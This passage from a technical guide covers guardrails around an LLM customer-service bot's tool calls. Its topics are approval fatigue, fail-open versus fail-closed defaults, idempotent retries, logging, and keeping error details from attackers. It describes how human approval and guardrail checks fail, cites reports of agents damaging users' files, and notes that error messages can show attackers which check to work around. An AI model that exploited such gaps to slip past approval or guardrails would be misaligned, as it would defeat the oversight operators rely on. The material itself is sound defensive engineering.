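The usual objection to human approval is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 33.6% said they had become less careful about approval requests over time, while only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Some people switch approval off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear.

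The shop could easily create the same problem. If the large chain from the earlier example required approval for every alert, a reviewer would spend hours a day on requests that were nearly all false alarms.

The standard response is to ask for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. Software would always refuse the dangerous actions and permit the low-risk ones, and a person would review only the rest. Anthropic's usage figures give this some support. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they seem to engage with larger decisions. But they may reject many of those plans because they want something different, not because the plans are unsafe.

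Yan's results are less encouraging, and suggest that cutting the number of requests won't make people careful by itself. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and participants saw 10 requests instead of the first group's 18, yet they approved 46.1% of the excessive actions. A third group set its own rules in advance, mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so they can't show what fewer requests would do over months of work.

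The shop should reserve approval for rare actions that it can't undo, and assume that the reviewer will sometimes approve a bad one. The relay's list of permitted recipients should still apply after the supervisor approves.

### When a check or an email fails

A system is fail-closed if it refuses a request when it can't complete a check, and fail-open if it lets the request through. NVIDIA recommends fail-closed for interfaces to outside services, but guardrail products differ in their defaults:

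- LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a guardrail that is fail-closed by default. If LiteLLM can't reach the guardrail's service, it returns an error.
- The sample settings in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* give fail-open as the default.
- LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* gives blocking as the default when the service is down. Operators can change this, but a configuration error always blocks the request.
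- Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* makes fail-closed the default for Model Armor, Google's screening service.
- Fiddler, an AI monitoring company, has two settings with opposite defaults. Its guardrail is fail-closed if LiteLLM can't reach it, but fail-open if one of its internal checks times out.

An operator who read only about Fiddler's first setting could believe that nothing passes unchecked.

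The furniture shop has to make this choice separately for the verdict and for the notification. Suppose it also has a rail that blocks abusive messages.

| What fails | If the shop blocks the conversation | If the conversation continues | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The abuse check | No customer gets an answer during the outage | Abusive messages reach the model | Block, and give a phone number |
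| `check_complaint` | No customer gets an answer, although this check never blocks messages | Serious complaints go unnoticed | Continue, and check the saved messages later |
| `email_supervisor` | Customers with serious complaints get an error | The supervisor doesn't hear about the complaint | Continue, and keep the alert in a queue |

If the model behind `check_complaint` is unavailable, the shop can save incoming messages and check them once it is back. This delays the checks but avoids both a flood of false alarms and missed emergencies. For the large chain, with 100,000 messages spread evenly over the day, treating every unchecked message as serious would produce more than 4,000 emails in a one-hour outage. Treating them all as harmless would miss about one real emergency in that hour.

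If the mail service is down, only the notification is missing, because the guardrail has already reached its verdict. Blocking the conversation would hurt the wrong customers, since the flow calls `email_supervisor` only for serious complaints. A customer asking about delivery dates would get a normal answer, while a customer reporting an injury would get an error. An attacker could also stop the bot from answering injured customers by flooding the shop's mail account until it was suspended.

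Letting the conversation continue is better only if the alert isn't lost. The shop's complaints system saves the message before the email goes out, so a record exists even if the email fails. The software can keep the alert in a queue, try again, and rely on the staff chat in the meantime. If neither the email nor the chat has worked after a few minutes, the software should use another route to alert whoever maintains the system. The bot shouldn't tell the customer that a supervisor has seen the complaint, because even a successful send shows only that the mail service accepted the email.

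Blocking is right when the next step is safe only if somebody has been told. For instance, a bot arranging a customer's return of a dangerous heater shouldn't confirm the collection until the warehouse has received the warning.

Developers can also make a system fail open by accident. If `check_complaint` catches every error and returns "no", an expired key will produce the same results as a day without complaints. NVIDIA tells developers to catch only the errors they can handle without changing the intended behaviour. It also supplies a test client that can imitate timeouts and error replies, so developers can test how the rail handles an outage before a real one happens.

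### Retrying an email that timed out

Retrying an action that seems to have failed can perform it twice. Suppose `email_supervisor` submits an alert to the relay, and the relay sends it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The function gets only a timeout, so it can't tell whether the request reached the relay. Retrying would send the supervisor a second email, but if the original request had been lost, the supervisor would get no email without a retry.

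Web requests come in several types, called methods. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, explain that some methods are idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has the same intended effect as making it once. GET, which fetches something, and DELETE are idempotent, but POST, which programs typically use to create something or send a message, is not.

Their draft internet standard describes how to make a POST request safe to repeat. The sender attaches an idempotency key, a unique value that identifies the request, and the receiving service remembers it:

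1. When a key is new, the service carries out the request and stores the result.
2. If the same request arrives again with the same key, the service returns the stored result and doesn't repeat the work.
3. If the original request is still running, the service replies with a conflict error, and the sender can try again later.
4. If the key arrives with different content, the service rejects the request.

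The sender has to create the key once and reuse it for every attempt, because generating a new key each time would give no protection. The shop could create a random key when it saves the complaint and store the two together. The key should be random because an attacker who guesses it may be able to retrieve another customer's stored result if the service doesn't also check who is asking.

An idempotency key works only if the receiving service supports it. Payment companies such as Stripe and PayPal support these keys under slightly different names, but an operator can't assume that a mail or automation service does. Services may also delete old keys, and a retry after that could repeat the action.

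NeMo Guardrails' web client does not retry requests unless the developer sets a retry policy. The default policy covers failed connections, timeouts and certain error codes, and waits a little longer before each attempt, but it excludes POST requests. NVIDIA tells developers to add POST only if the service's documentation says a retry is safe or the request uses an idempotency key or something similar. It also warns against adding POST for every service at once.

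The client also checks certificates to guard against servers posing as the mail service, and it does not follow redirects, so a service cannot redirect a customer's complaint to another address. Requests time out after 30 seconds by default.

The shop's flow waits for each action to finish, so a customer could be left watching an empty chat window for thirty seconds, which is a long time. NVIDIA's sample code sets a limit of 10 seconds. A better option would be for the action to put the alert in a queue, which takes a fraction of a second, and for a separate program to send it and handle any retries.

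How much a duplicate matters depends on the action. Two emails about case C00004711 waste a few seconds of the supervisor's time, so the shop can reasonably retry the alert even without an idempotency key. It shouldn't retry a refund or a claim to the insurer without one.

### What to record

If the insurer receives a report of an injury that never happened, somebody has to find out why. NVIDIA's guidelines list five things to log for every interaction:

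1. The text that triggered the action.
2. How the software turned that text into a call, including the parameters.
3. The authorisation behind the call, such as the user's name, their role, how and when they logged in, and when their access expires.
4. The request to the outside service and its result.
5. How the result went back into the model's prompt.

Together, these records would show whether a customer invented the injury, the model supplied a wrong value, or someone called the action without going through the guardrail. For actions that need approval, the shop should also record who approved the request and what the screen showed them.

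A log like this can become the most sensitive file the shop owns. It would contain customers' names, injuries and legal threats, and many companies give more people access to their logs than to their complaints. In its security guidelines, NVIDIA recommends logging the text that triggered each call and the call's result, but in its instructions for the web client, it tells developers not to log credentials, unfiltered error details, or the contents of requests or replies.

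The shop can largely satisfy both by keeping the customer's words only in the complaints system. The log would record the case number, flow, time and result, and an investigator with permission could look up the message. This is easy with the narrower `email_supervisor`, because its only parameter is a case number. A tool that accepted free text would put that text in the log every time. The complaints system would still hold private text, so the shop should decide how long to keep it and who may read it.

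If a developer switches the feature on, NeMo's web client can also produce monitoring data with very little private content. It records details such as the method, server address, request size, reply status and number of retries, but not the content. This data would show that emails had started to fail at noon, but not whose complaint was in them, so it can't replace the fuller log.

The client removes credentials, query parameters and fragments from the web addresses it records, but NVIDIA doesn't mention removing the path, the part after the server's name. The path of a Slack webhook contains the secret, so a shop that posts alerts this way should check whether the secret appears in a recorded address before giving anyone access to the monitoring data.

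### What the user should see when something fails

An attacker can learn how a system works from its error messages. For example, the message "The mail relay rejected this recipient" reveals that the bot can send email and that something checks the address, so the attacker knows what to try next. NVIDIA therefore tells developers to "fail gracefully and secretly" by rewriting any error from the outside service before the user sees it.

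NeMo Guardrails can produce error messages that are too informative to show users. With an optional setting, it returns an exception, a structured error report, when it blocks a message. The sample exception in NVIDIA's *Exceptions and Error Handling* identifies the "self check input" flow as the one that blocked the input. This detail helps developers, but if an application displayed it, an attacker would learn which check to work around.

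Hiding error details from customers makes faults harder to find. If a customer reports only that "something went wrong", the shop's staff can't tell from the report whether the order number was mistyped or the mail key had expired. Permission errors are even harder to find, because NVIDIA advises never showing them to the customer. If the shop misconfigures a customer's account, the customer gets an odd answer and has no error to report.

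A reference number recovers much of what is lost when the application hides an explanation from the customer. NVIDIA gives each exception a unique identifier and a timestamp, so the application could show the customer the identifier and keep the explanation in the log. The shop should put a number on every conversation, because a number that appeared only when it refused permission would reveal that a hidden tool exists. Developers can also turn on full error messages in a test system that customers can't reach.

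The bot shouldn't let an injured customer believe that help is on its way just to keep its tools secret. If the shop can't save a complaint, the bot should say so and ask the customer to phone, which reveals nothing about the mail service. For any message that mentions an injury, the bot could give the phone number whether or not the alert went out. An attacker then couldn't compare replies to learn whether it was sent, and the customer would have another way to reach a person.
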